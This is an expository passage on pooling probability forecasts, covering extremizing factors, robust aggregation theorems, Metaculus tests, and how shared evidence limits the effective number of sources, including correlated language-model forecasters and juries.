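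In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later analyzed tournament data and divided the gains from different pooling methods into less bias, less noise and better use of the forecasters' information. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and extracted more information. We would expect this from the variance argument, because averaging cancels people's random errors but does little to add up what they separately know.

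Each year, the project promoted its top 1% of forecasters to a group of "superforecasters", who worked together in teams. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) report in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that the average forecast of such a team often needed little or no extremizing. They attribute this to members who were well informed and had shared most of what they knew, so each forecast already reflected most of the team's evidence.

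### A model of partly shared evidence

The same paper turns this explanation into a mathematical model. In the model, there are many tiny pieces of evidence, some for the event and some against. The event happens if their total is positive, and its base rate is 1/2. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. Every forecaster is therefore calibrated, and forecasts differ only because forecasters saw different pieces.

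If all the forecasters saw the same pieces of evidence, their forecasts are identical and the average is right. If no two of them saw the same piece, the best forecast adds up what they saw and can be very extreme. For cases in between, Satopää and colleagues compare the average with the forecast of an imagined observer who has seen every piece that any forecaster saw. They measure each forecast's distance from 1/2 in probits, a scale based on the bell curve that behaves much like log-odds. Dividing the observer's distance by the average's gives the factor by which it would have been right to multiply the average's distance on that question.

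The ratio varies from one question to the next. Its median is above 1 whenever the forecasters saw different evidence, so a small push outwards is more likely to move the average towards the observer's forecast than away from it. Their formulas give these values for two equally well-informed forecasters:

| Share of all evidence each one saw | Part of that share they have in common | Median factor | How often a small push helps |
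|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 2.31 | always |
| 20% | half | 1.43 | 72% |
| 20% | nine tenths | 1.07 | 59% |
| 50% | half | 1.89 | 79% |
| 50% | nine tenths | 1.11 | 64% |

When forecasters share nine tenths of their evidence, extremizing the average moves it in the right direction only slightly more than half the time, and the median extremizing factor would bring little improvement. The result also applies only to small adjustments, and with this much overlap a factor of 2 would usually overshoot.

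In the table, better-informed forecasters need more extremizing when overlap is the same, so expertise alone doesn't explain why the experts' average needed less. But experts who each saw half the evidence and shared nine tenths of it would need a factor of only 1.11, compared with 1.43 for novices who each saw a fifth and shared half of it. Experts on geopolitics probably do read many of the same reports, which would explain the finding.

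Satopää and colleagues also tested a version of the model on 123 questions answered by 44 superforecasters, with about 24 forecasts per question. This version assumes that all forecasters are equally well informed and that every pair shares the same amount of information. For each question, it estimates both quantities from the forecasts on that one question alone. Forecasts far from 1/2 suggest well-informed people, and forecasts close to each other suggest shared evidence. Because it uses only these forecasts, the method is attractive when there is no record of past outcomes.

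The model's Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the linear pool, 0.128 for the logarithmic pool and 0.152 for always forecasting the frequency with which the events happened. The improvement on the logarithmic pool is small, as expected for forecasters who had worked together. Part of it may come from the events being uncommon. Only 23 of the 123 happened, and the model pushes forecasts away from 1/2, so it moves a forecast of 0.3 down towards the true frequency of 19%. This would have helped even if the forecasters had no separate evidence.

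### When the premises fail

The first premise fails when forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the coin-watchers still have separate evidence, each piece justifying a probability of 2/3, but they each report 4/5. Their average is then 4/5, which happens to be the right answer, and extremizing would make it too high. If they each report 0.9 instead, the average has to be lowered to 4/5.

The variance argument extends easily to this case. Let b be the slope of the outcome on a single forecaster's probability. It is 1 for a calibrated forecaster, below 1 for an overconfident one and above 1 for an underconfident one. If all the forecasters have the same b, the factor for their average becomes

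b × n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For coin-watchers who say 4/5 or 1/5, b is 5/9, and multiplying it by 1.8 gives a factor of 1. If they watched the same flip, r is 1 and the factor is 5/9, which brings 4/5 back to 2/3.

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) describes how a linear pool tends towards underconfidence as the forecasters become more diverse, but can stay overconfident if the individuals are. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the known biases in human judgment mostly lead to overconfidence, which would shrink or reverse the effect they describe. In later data they found best factors below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were far too extreme. The factors above 1 in the tournament's first year therefore suggest that separate evidence, noise and caution together outweighed any overconfidence.

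A fitted factor cannot separate these causes, but each forecaster's record can show whether caution contributed, because cautious forecasters are underconfident even individually. If caution explains the factor, a value learned on one group will be too high for a bolder group, even if both have equally diverse evidence.

The second premise fails when forecasters share their evidence before they answer. If the coin-watchers tell each other what they saw, both will say 4/5. Their forecasts are calibrated, and the average is correct. Multiplying their odds as if they had separate evidence would count each flip twice and give 16/17, or 0.94. The same applies to AI agents that exchange findings before stating their probabilities.

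Discussion can also make forecasters agree without sharing any evidence. If one coin-watcher defers to the other, both say 2/3, and their two forecasts support only 2/3, even though evidence from a second flip was available. The average needs no extremizing whether the group shares evidence or one member defers, but the group that shares its evidence has the better forecast.

Even when forecasters are calibrated and have entirely separate evidence, the third premise leaves a gap, because it may not be possible to tell from the forecasts alone how the pieces of evidence fit together. This medical example adapts an abstract one by Satopää and colleagues. A patient is equally likely to be taking only the first of two drugs, only the second, both or neither. One doctor knows only whether the patient takes the first drug, and the other knows only about the second. The table gives the chance of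 recovery under two assumptions about how the drugs combine.

| | Both drugs | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs' benefits add up | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The drugs interfere | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Under either assumption, a doctor whose drug the patient takes should say 0.7, and a doctor whose drug the patient doesn't take should say 0.5. The base rate is 0.6 under both assumptions, and each pair of forecasts is as common under one as under the other. The variance formula also gives a factor of 2 under both, since the doctors' forecasts are uncorrelated. But when both doctors say 0.7, the chance of recovery is 0.8 if the benefits add up and only 0.6 if the drugs interfere. Extremizing moves the average from 0.7 to 0.8, which is correct if the benefits add up but increases the error if the drugs interfere.

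The variance result still holds when the drugs interfere, because it describes the best straight-line fit over all patients, and those who take neither drug do much worse than the average forecast suggests. It does not guarantee a better forecast for each patient. To do better, whoever combines the two forecasts would have to ask the doctors why they said 0.7.

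## How far to extremize, and away from which starting point

Extremizing an average requires choosing a factor and a starting point to move away from. A bad starting point can do more damage than a bad factor. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two sources each give a probability of 30%. If their evidence is independent, each report has a likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9. Together they raise the odds from 1:9 to about 1.65:1, a probability of 62%.

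The tournament studies mostly multiplied log-odds directly, which moves a forecast away from 50%. Doing that here with a factor of 2 gives 16%. Both sources indicated that the claim was much more likely than usual, but the pooled figure falls almost back to the base rate.

| Method (in log-odds) | Result for two reports of 30%, base rate 10% |
|---|---|
| Average | 30% |
| Factor of 2 away from 50% | 16% |
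| Factor of 1.29 away from 10% | 39% |
| Factor of √3 (about 1.73) away from 10% | 54% |
| Adding both sources' evidence | 62% |

If the two sources had read the same document, the right answer would be 30%. So 16% is worse than the plain average whether or not the sources share their evidence. The factors 1.29 and √3 come from a theorem about sources whose overlap is unknown. The recommended factor is 1.29 for two sources and approaches √3 as the number of sources grows.

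### A guarantee when the overlap is unknown

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a rule that does well even when the experts' evidence overlaps in the worst possible way. They assume that each expert reports the correct expected value given that expert's evidence, and that whoever combines the reports knows the base rate but not how the evidence overlaps. A rule's score is the share it achieves of the possible reduction in squared error, so always forecasting the base rate scores 0 and a forecaster who had seen all the experts' evidence would score 1.

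If the adversary can choose anything, no rule can guarantee a score above 0. For example, if two people each see a separate toss of a fair coin, each must give a probability of 1/2 to the claim that the tosses differ, although together they know whether it is true. To exclude such cases, Neyman and Roughgarden assume that the experts' evidence is substitutable, meaning roughly that the more one already knows, the less another expert's evidence is worth.

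The simplest version of this assumption is too weak. Cryptographers can split a secret so that any three people can read it together but any two learn nothing. If the number of people needed is drawn at random and announced, each extra person's share adds the same value on average, so the simple condition holds. But the individual forecasts are uninformative unless one share is enough to read the secret. The stricter condition, projective substitutes, compares any two groups of experts. If both learn what one more expert knows, the first must not become worse at predicting the second's estimate. The coin-watchers with separate flips of the two-thirds coin satisfy this condition, and so do experts who all read the same document.

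Under this assumption, the rule moves the average of k experts away from the base rate by the factor

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1).

| Number of experts | Score guaranteed by trusting one at random | By averaging | By extremizing | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.58 |
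| k, when large | 1/k | about 1.87/k | about 2.60/k | close to √3 |

These are minimum scores, and a rule can do much better in an ordinary case. For the two coin-watchers, averaging scores 0.80 if they saw separate flips and 1 if they saw the same flip. Extremizing by 1.29 scores about 0.92 in both cases, so it is more accurate than averaging when the evidence is separate but less accurate when it is duplicated.

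The factor also stays small in large groups because the experts' evidence may be duplicated. If all the experts know the same thing, their average is already right, and extremizing it by a factor of d loses (d − 1)² of the available improvement. A factor of 2 loses all of it, so no larger factor can guarantee an improvement, however many experts there are. Even √3 loses 54%. If instead k experts each know a separate part of a total, the right factor is k.

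The exact value √3 comes from an optimization in the proof. The proof shows that two experts' forecasts must differ by at least some multiple a of what they could still learn from each other, minus an allowance for what they already know. With many experts, the largest factor this argument supports is d = 8a/(4a² + 1), and the guaranteed score is ad²/k. Substituting for d gives a score of 64a³/(k(4a² + 1)²), which is largest when 4a² = 3, so d = √3.

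For two experts, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no rule can guarantee more than 0.76. For large groups, they prove only that no fixed factor can guarantee more than about 4/k, so √3 may not be the best choice there.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the base rate. Suppose two shop managers each know their own shop's sales and forecast the total for both shops, using the usual figure for the other shop. Both forecast 110. If the usual total is 100, each shop must have sold 60 (60 plus the usual 50 is 110), so the true total is 120. If the usual total is 120, each shop sold 50, so the true total is 100. Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell whether to adjust up or down from 110. Neyman and Roughgarden show that without the base rate, no rule can guarantee a better result than averaging for two experts, or a much better one for larger groups.

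Assuming independence instead of substitutability still doesn't give a rule a good worst-case guarantee. *Robust forecast aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) found that when experts' evidence is conditionally independent and of the same kind, no rule's worst case remains better than that of always answering 50% as the number of experts grows. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) reports that when several calibrated forecasts are seen together, their calibration can provide enough structure for a rule to beat standard best-expert benchmarks.

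### The theorem is about values, not log-odds

Neyman and Roughgarden use economic growth as an example. If growth is usually 3% and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, the average forecast is 1.3%. Extremizing away from 3% by the factor for three experts, 1.42, moves the forecast to 0.6%.

The theorem covers averages of probabilities, with accuracy measured by the Brier score, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For two reports of 30% and a base rate of 10%, the recommended estimate is 10% plus 1.29 times 20 percentage points, or 36%. A factor of √3 would give 45%. The figures of 39% and 54% in the first table come from applying the same factors to log-odds, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

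The proof does not carry over because it relies on a calibrated expert's forecasts averaging to the base rate, and log-odds don't average this way. Suppose the base rate is 10% and a calibrated source gives a probability of 30% a quarter of the time and 3.3% otherwise. Its probabilities average 10%, but its average log-odds correspond to about 6%.

Log-odds are still the safer scale, since a large factor can push a probability above 1 when applied to it directly. But √3 is only a plausible guess for the factor in log-odds, and it has to be checked against past forecasts.

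### A test on Metaculus

A forum post ran such a check on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. It averaged the log-odds, giving recent forecasts more weight, and multiplied the result by the theorem's factor. Most questions had dozens of forecasters, so the factor was usually about 1.7. Lower is better for both scores, and the log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

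| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds, factor of 1.55 away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds, theorem's factor away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds, theorem's factor away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The post's author chose 1.55 because it fitted these questions well. The theorem's factor did almost as well without any fitting, so the improvement is less likely to be due to overfitting. A large factor can still make forecasts worse, as in a related test on about 850 questions, where a factor of 2.5 raised the log loss from 0.371 to 0.387.

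The best result came from a starting point of 36%, the share of these same questions that resolved as yes. A forecaster could not have known that figure in advance, although the post gives some evidence that the rate was fairly stable over time.

Another reason for caution is that this result seems to conflict with a commenter's report that Metaculus users already tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. With a factor of √3, extremizing away from 36% instead of 50% makes every pooled forecast 0.42 higher in log-odds, so a pooled 40% becomes 43% instead of 33%. If forecasts were already too high, this should make them worse. Both findings could be true if extremizing away from 50% had pushed many low forecasts too far down, but the published scores don't show whether that happened.

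The same commenter argued that the whole improvement might come from correcting underconfidence that Metaculus had since largely fixed. By the site's own measure, its forecasts were underconfident by 22% before 2020 and by only 4% afterwards. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve them, but that factor may not help with new ones. Forecasters on the site can also see each other's forecasts, so they share more of what they know.

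The post's author replied that a community's confidence probably changes slowly, so a factor fitted to the last 100 resolved questions should suit the next 100. He gave such a factor about a 70% chance of beating the plain average of log-odds. When the commenter tried this on past data, the updated factor did slightly better than the plain average of log-odds and the median over roughly the last 200 questions, but the three were almost indistinguishable.

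This mostly supports the commenter. Under the variance argument, a pooled forecast should be underconfident when forecasters have separate evidence, so the early improvement does not count against that argument. But the amount of correction needed seems to have changed within a few years on a single site. A factor fitted to old forecasts therefore needs regular checking, even if the forecasters still answer the same kinds of questions.

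### When the average should move inwards

Sometimes the right answer is closer to the base rate than the average is. Lichtendahl and colleagues study this using rules they call Bayesian ensembles. These rules convert each expert's probability into the evidence it implies, add up that evidence, and convert the total back into a probability. Like the general weight formula, they count the base rate only once. This usually moves the answer away from the base rate, but evidence the experts share can reverse the effect.

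In one example, two experts estimate the probability that a future borrower will default on a loan. Every default rate is equally likely at first, so the base rate is 1/2. Each expert has seen two past loans. An expert who saw two defaults says 3/4, and one who saw a default and a repayment says 1/2.

| Reports | Average | Correct if they saw four different loans | Correct if they saw one loan in common |
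|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 3/4 and 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If one expert reports 3/4, the other reports 1/2, and they saw one loan in common, that loan must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Together they saw two defaults and one repayment, which justifies a forecast of 0.60. The average of their reports, 0.625, is higher because it counts the shared default twice and the repayment once. With the same overlap, two reports of 3/4 should still be extremized, though less than if the experts had seen four different loans.

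The average can also be too far from the base rate when the evidence is entirely separate, especially if the sources are on opposite sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10%, one source estimates 30% and an independent source estimates 4%. The average is 17%, but combining the evidence gives 14%. The first estimate raises the odds by a factor of 3.9 and the second lowers them by a factor of 2.7, so they largely cancel. The average misses much of this because it compares them in percentage points, and 30% is 20 points above the base rate while 4% is only 6 points below it.

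The published version of the work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, tested such an ensemble on several public datasets. The ensemble made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate than when they all fell on one side. Someone with only the probabilities and the base rate can easily check which situation applies.

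Those percentages do not show how often sources overlap, because they come from a comparison with the average of probabilities. In the example of 30% and 4%, adding the evidence gives 14%, which is farther from the base rate than the logarithmic pool (12%) but closer to it than the average of probabilities (17%). The same answer therefore extremizes one average and anti-extremizes the other. A fitted ensemble can also end up closer to the base rate simply because it gives more weight to a model that was already closer.

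Two datasets in the earlier version show that similar models may need little extremizing. Lichtendahl and colleagues trained three standard machine-learning models to predict defaults on about 1.06 million home loans (base rate 8.5%) and defects in about 73,000 used cars (base rate 12.3%). Their ensemble made the average less extreme for about 20% of the loans and 19% of the cars. The models' weights added up to only 1.06 for the loans and 1.08 for the cars, far below the 3 that would suit three independent sources on a log-odds scale. This makes sense because all three models learned from the same records.

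The improvements in accuracy were also small. For the loans, the log loss was 0.2347 for the plain average, 0.2337 for the best single model and 0.2327 for the ensemble. An extremized average of log-odds, with no separate term for the base rate, scored 0.2329. For the cars, the log loss was 0.2966 for the plain average, 0.2928 for the extremized log-odds and 0.2925 for the ensemble.

### When all the forecasters share a misleading starting point

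Historical frequencies are not always available, and forecasters may not start from them anyway. Many people assume that the largest city in a US state is its capital. If asked whether Jacksonville is the capital of Florida, they may start out leaning towards yes. A few people know that the capital is Tallahassee and bring the average down, but perhaps not below 50%. Extremizing away from 50% then increases the error.

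Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Meta-beliefs*, estimate the shared starting point by asking one extra question. Each person gives their own probability and also guesses the average probability given by everyone else. Someone with no private evidence should expect that average to equal their own forecast, while someone whose evidence raises their forecast above the starting point should expect the average to be above it too, but by less. The shared starting point is therefore the probability at which people's forecasts equal their guesses about others.

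Suppose people who say 90% guess that others average 80%, and people who say 50% guess 60%. The straight line through these answers is

guess about others = 0.35 + 0.5 × own forecast.

The guess equals the forecast when both are 0.35/(1 − 0.5), or 70%. If the group's average forecast is 60%, its private evidence points downwards from 70%. Extremizing by a factor of 2 away from 50% raises the 60% to 69%, while extremizing by the same factor away from the estimated starting point of 70% lowers it to 49%.

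Peker and Wilkening tested the method on 908 sets of answers to true-or-false statements about science, state capitals, American football and the prices of artworks. Between 79 and 99 people answered each one. Of the 33 false statements about state capitals, 23 had an average forecast above 50%.

| Starting point | False statements moved towards 0 | True statements moved towards 1 | Total moved the right way |
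|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 209 of 472 | 415 of 436 | 624 of 908 |
| Estimated from guesses about others | 432 of 472 | 269 of 436 | 701 of 908 |

The method corrects many errors on false statements but creates new ones on true statements. With a factor of 3, it lowered the Brier score by 0.066 on average compared with extremizing away from 50%. The median improvement was under 0.001, so most of the benefit came from questions where the usual method had been badly wrong. It improved scores substantially on science and state capitals, but the two methods performed about equally on football and art.

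Palley and Soll's earlier method, minimal pivoting, uses the same answers. It moves the average forecast away from the average guess about others' forecasts by the difference between the two averages. Peker and Wilkening found this adjustment too small on these questions.

Estimating where the forecasters started does not show whether that starting point was right. The general weight formula uses the base rate twice, inside the brackets and at the front. If the forecasters' shared starting point is wrong, the brackets should contain that starting point and the front should contain the true base rate. For example, only 17 of the 50 statements about state capitals (34%) were true. If a group started from 70% and its forecasts averaged 60%, adding twice its average evidence to the 34% base rate would give 18%, while adding it to 70% would give 49%. This correction requires an outside base rate,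 and Peker and Wilkening designed their method for cases where there is no record to supply one.

The estimate can also fail. On two science questions where almost everyone knew the answer, the calculation gave a starting point outside 0 to 1, and Peker and Wilkening left both questions out. Their proof assumes only two possible situations, one in which the claim is more likely and one in which it is less likely. They also construct a case with more than two situations, where private evidence reveals a lot about other people's forecasts but little about the claim, and the method moves the average the wrong way. They expect such cases to be rare.

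## How dependence reduces the value of another source

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, compares two groups of three analysts to show that the number of reports can differ from the amount of evidence behind them. All six analysts predict that a firm will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst has read the firm's audited accounts, another has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its main suppliers. Analysts in the second group give different and detailed arguments, but they all took their facts from one credit-rating report. The first group should move a listener much further from the base rate than the second, and how much further depends on what the analysts in the second group have in common.

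### Four kinds of dependence

When a news site reprints an agency story word for word, the reprint adds nothing. Anyone who had the original could have produced it.

If two analysts each read the same 200-page credit report, the second reading helps to catch mistakes such as a misread table or a missed footnote, but it does not help if the report itself is wrong.

Sources that look at different documents can also make the same mistakes, because they share methods or training. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, a set of slides on group decisions, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis. Even advisers who never spoke to each other shared theoretical assumptions about the economy, as well as evidence such as apparently safe bank balance sheets. Another adviser from the same school could contribute facts about another bank, but would be unlikely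 to notice an error in the school's theory.

Finally, sources may share a prior. Suppose two analysts both start from a default rate of 20% for the firm's industry (odds of 1:4). Each then finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and reports 50%. Counting the shared base rate once gives combined odds of 4:1, or 80%. But if the default rate should have been 5%, the same evidence justifies only 46%, and the analysts' agreement does not reveal the mistake.

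Dependence makes a source worthless only when it is a verbatim copy of another. Most real groups of sources combine several other kinds of dependence. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote Winkler's earlier observation that experts often have some common training, may see the same data and may use similar statistical procedures.

### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as good as a given number of dependent ones. Their sources estimate a quantity, such as next year's oil price, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose each source's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of k estimates then has an error variance of

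v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, two sources are worth 2/1.3, or 1.54 independent ones. Ten are worth 10/3.7, or 2.70, and a hundred are worth 100/30.7, or 3.26. Going from ten sources to a hundred adds little more than half an independent source. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches the reciprocal of the correlation, which is 3.33 here.

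| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

Easwaran and colleagues suggest using the effective number as the extremizing factor in log-odds. This is exactly right if the claim is about which of two values a quantity has, and the sources' errors are normal and equally correlated. Suppose ten sources all give a probability of 2/3 to a claim with a base rate of 1/2. If they are independent, the combined probability is 0.999. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 2.70, so the combined odds are 2 to the power 2.70, or about 6.5:1, and the probability is 0.87. A hundred such sources would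 raise it to 0.905, and no number of them would raise it above 0.91.

The ρ in this formula is different from the r in the variance argument's extremizing factor, although the two formulas look alike. For the coin-watchers with separate flips, r was 1/9 and ρ is 0.

Using the wrong correlation can give absurd results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". Putting 0.77 into the formula would make them worth 1.18 independent sources. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Forecasts short of certainty are therefore all too low when the event happens and all too high when it doesn't, so their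 errors are correlated even if the sources have nothing in common. For the two coin-watchers with separate flips, the correlation is 8/9, so the formula would value them at 1.06 sources when they are worth two. The three models may well depend heavily on each other, but the 0.77 correlation is not good evidence of it.

Studies of human experts can have a similar problem. Broomell and Budescu list high correlations between experts, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and suggest that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. Where these figures compare judgments rather than errors, part of the correlation may arise because good sources tend to agree.

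Recording only whether each answer is right or wrong largely avoids this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven model families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. Five of them were worth 1.96, and a larger panel of similar models would be worth at most about 2.6.

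Some of that correlation could arise because some sentence pairs are harder than others. To check, Kohli shuffled each model's mistakes among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent, and the correlation fell to 0.06. So human disagreement explains little of the overlap, although the pairs that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people. Shared training could plausibly explain the rest.

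When choosing which source to add next, correlation matters as much as accuracy. Suppose the first source has an error variance of 1. Adding an equally accurate source whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with the first's raises the effective number of sources to only 1.05. Adding a source with twice the error variance but uncorrelated errors raises it to 1.5, if that source gets half as much weight as the first. Broomell and Budescu credit Hogarth (1978) with the general point that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation can be more valuable than adding the most accurate ones.

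### Several readings of one document

Clemen and Winkler's formula takes the correlation as given. Bara derives it for sources that all read the same document, using a model with two kinds of error:

evidence in the document (E) = truth + document error

each report = E + that reader's own reading error

Suppose all the errors are independent, the document error has a variance of 9, and each reading error has a variance of 16. One report then has an error variance of 25, so it is typically off by about 5.

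Now average m reports. The reading errors partly cancel, but every report contains the same document error, so the variance of the average is 9 + 16/m. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. In general, with a document variance of σ² and a reading variance of ν², it equals

1 / (σ² + ν²/m).

Precision can't exceed 1/σ², which is 1/9 here, however many reports come in. It approaches that limit quickly. The second report raises precision from 0.040 to 0.059, while the sixteenth adds less than 0.001.

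The correlation between two reports' errors is the share of their variance that comes from the document, 9/25, or 0.36. Putting this into the effective-number formula gives the same results as the model. Four readings are worth 4/2.08, or 1.92, independent reports, and no number of readings can be worth more than 1/0.36, or 2.78.

Reading errors may not be independent either, particularly if all the readers are copies of one language model that tends to misread the same kind of table. Suppose the reading errors have a correlation of 0.5. Half of their variance, 8, is then common to all the reports, and averaging can't remove it. The variance of the average becomes 17 + 8/m, so it never falls below 17.

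| Number of reports | Separate documents and independent readings | One document, independent readings | One document, reading errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.92 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 16 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| Ceiling | none | 2.78 | 1.47 |

The entries are effective numbers of sources. Bara measured a correlation of about 0.72 between a small language model's repeated readings. That correlation would lower the ceiling in this example to 1.22. At a correlation of 1, every report is in effect a copy of one reading, so the ceiling is 1.

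The ceiling set by the document does not depend on errors being normally distributed. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that reports made solely from a document cannot together contain more information about the truth than the document does. Someone who has the document can write any number of summaries, translations and critiques of it without gathering new evidence. If those texts allowed a better forecast than the document alone, that person could write them and make the better forecast, so the document would already have been enough to make it.

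This limit applies to an ideal reader. A real reader may well learn something from a summary that brings out a point they had missed, which is why the effective number in the table rises above 1. Bara uses the term "epistemic Sybil" only for a report that adds no information to the reports already received. The name comes from the Sybil attack in computer security, where one participant poses as many. Treating every later report on a document as an epistemic Sybil would also be a mistake, because it would value four independent readings at 1 when they are worth 1.92.

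### Juries that hear the same evidence

The accuracy of a majority vote has a similar ceiling when jurors share the same evidence. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors vote independently, and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courtrooms don't meet the independence condition. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit will infer that the evidence in court was misleading, and will expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the defendant's guilt, the first ten wouldn't change the observer's prediction of the eleventh.

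In Dietrich and List's model, jurors' votes depend on the truth only through a shared body of evidence, and are independent once that evidence is fixed. Each juror is more likely than not to vote as an ideal reader of the evidence would, but even an ideal reader will be wrong if the evidence is misleading, for example because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In earlier models, some jurors follow opinion leaders or belong to the same school of thought. This usually made reliability increase more slowly with jury size, but large juries still approached certainty as long as the votes were not too strongly correlated.

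To see the effect on a listener's probability, suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, the evidence points to the correct verdict 90% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is then right 66% of the time. The next table compares this jury with one whose members are also right 66% of the time but have independent evidence.

| Unanimous votes for guilty | Probability of guilt, independent evidence | Probability of guilt, shared evidence |
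|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.965 | 0.889 |
| 12 | 0.9997 | 0.900 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.900 |

With three jurors, the shared evidence makes little difference. With twelve, a guilty verdict is nearly certain to be correct if the jurors' evidence is independent, but has a one-in-ten chance of convicting an innocent person if they share evidence. In Dietrich and List's example, the jury with shared evidence can never reach a required 95% probability of guilt, even if it has ten million members who all agree.

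Unanimity also matters little in a very large jury of this kind, where a 70% vote for guilty supports the same probability (0.900) as a unanimous one. Either result is enough to establish which way the evidence points, and we can't learn anything more from the votes.

Repeated answers from one language model show the same pattern. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that when a system runs a model many times and takes the most common answer, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. If that share is 80%, accuracy will settle at 80% however many runs the system adds. The runs can be independent draws from the model and still have correlated errors across questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others.

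In the jury model, whether votes are independent depends on what one holds fixed, because votes that are independent given the evidence are dependent given only the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, later distinguished four notions of independent opinion and argued that the right one depends on the causal network through which people form their views.

### What two agreeing reports leave open

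To use any of these models, one has to know how the reports came about. Bara uses a two-report example to prove that one can't always infer this from the reports alone. In it, a claim has a base rate of 1/2. Two reports support it, and each has a 70% chance of being right.

If the second report is a copy of the first, the odds are 7:3 and the probability is 0.7. If the reports are conditionally independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The odds are then 49:9, a probability of about 0.845.

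A pooling rule that uses only the two reports and their reliability gets the same inputs in both situations, so it must give the same answer. The correct answers, 0.700 and 0.845, are about 0.145 apart, so the rule must be off by at least 0.072 in one of the situations. The midpoint, 0.772, is off by 0.072 in both. Picking an answer at random does not help, because its average distances from the two correct answers still add up to at least 0.145.

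The minimum error grows with the number of agreeing reports. With ten reports, the correct answer is 0.700 if nine are copies and 0.9998 if all are independent, so any single answer is off by at least 0.15 in one of the two cases. Disagreement would show that the reports are not all copies.

If the two reports' mistakes have an intermediate correlation of 0.3, both reports are right 55.3% of the time and both are wrong 15.3% of the time, which justifies a probability of 0.783 when they agree. The effective-number formula gives 0.786, a good approximation even though the reports are yes-or-no answers and their errors are not normally distributed.

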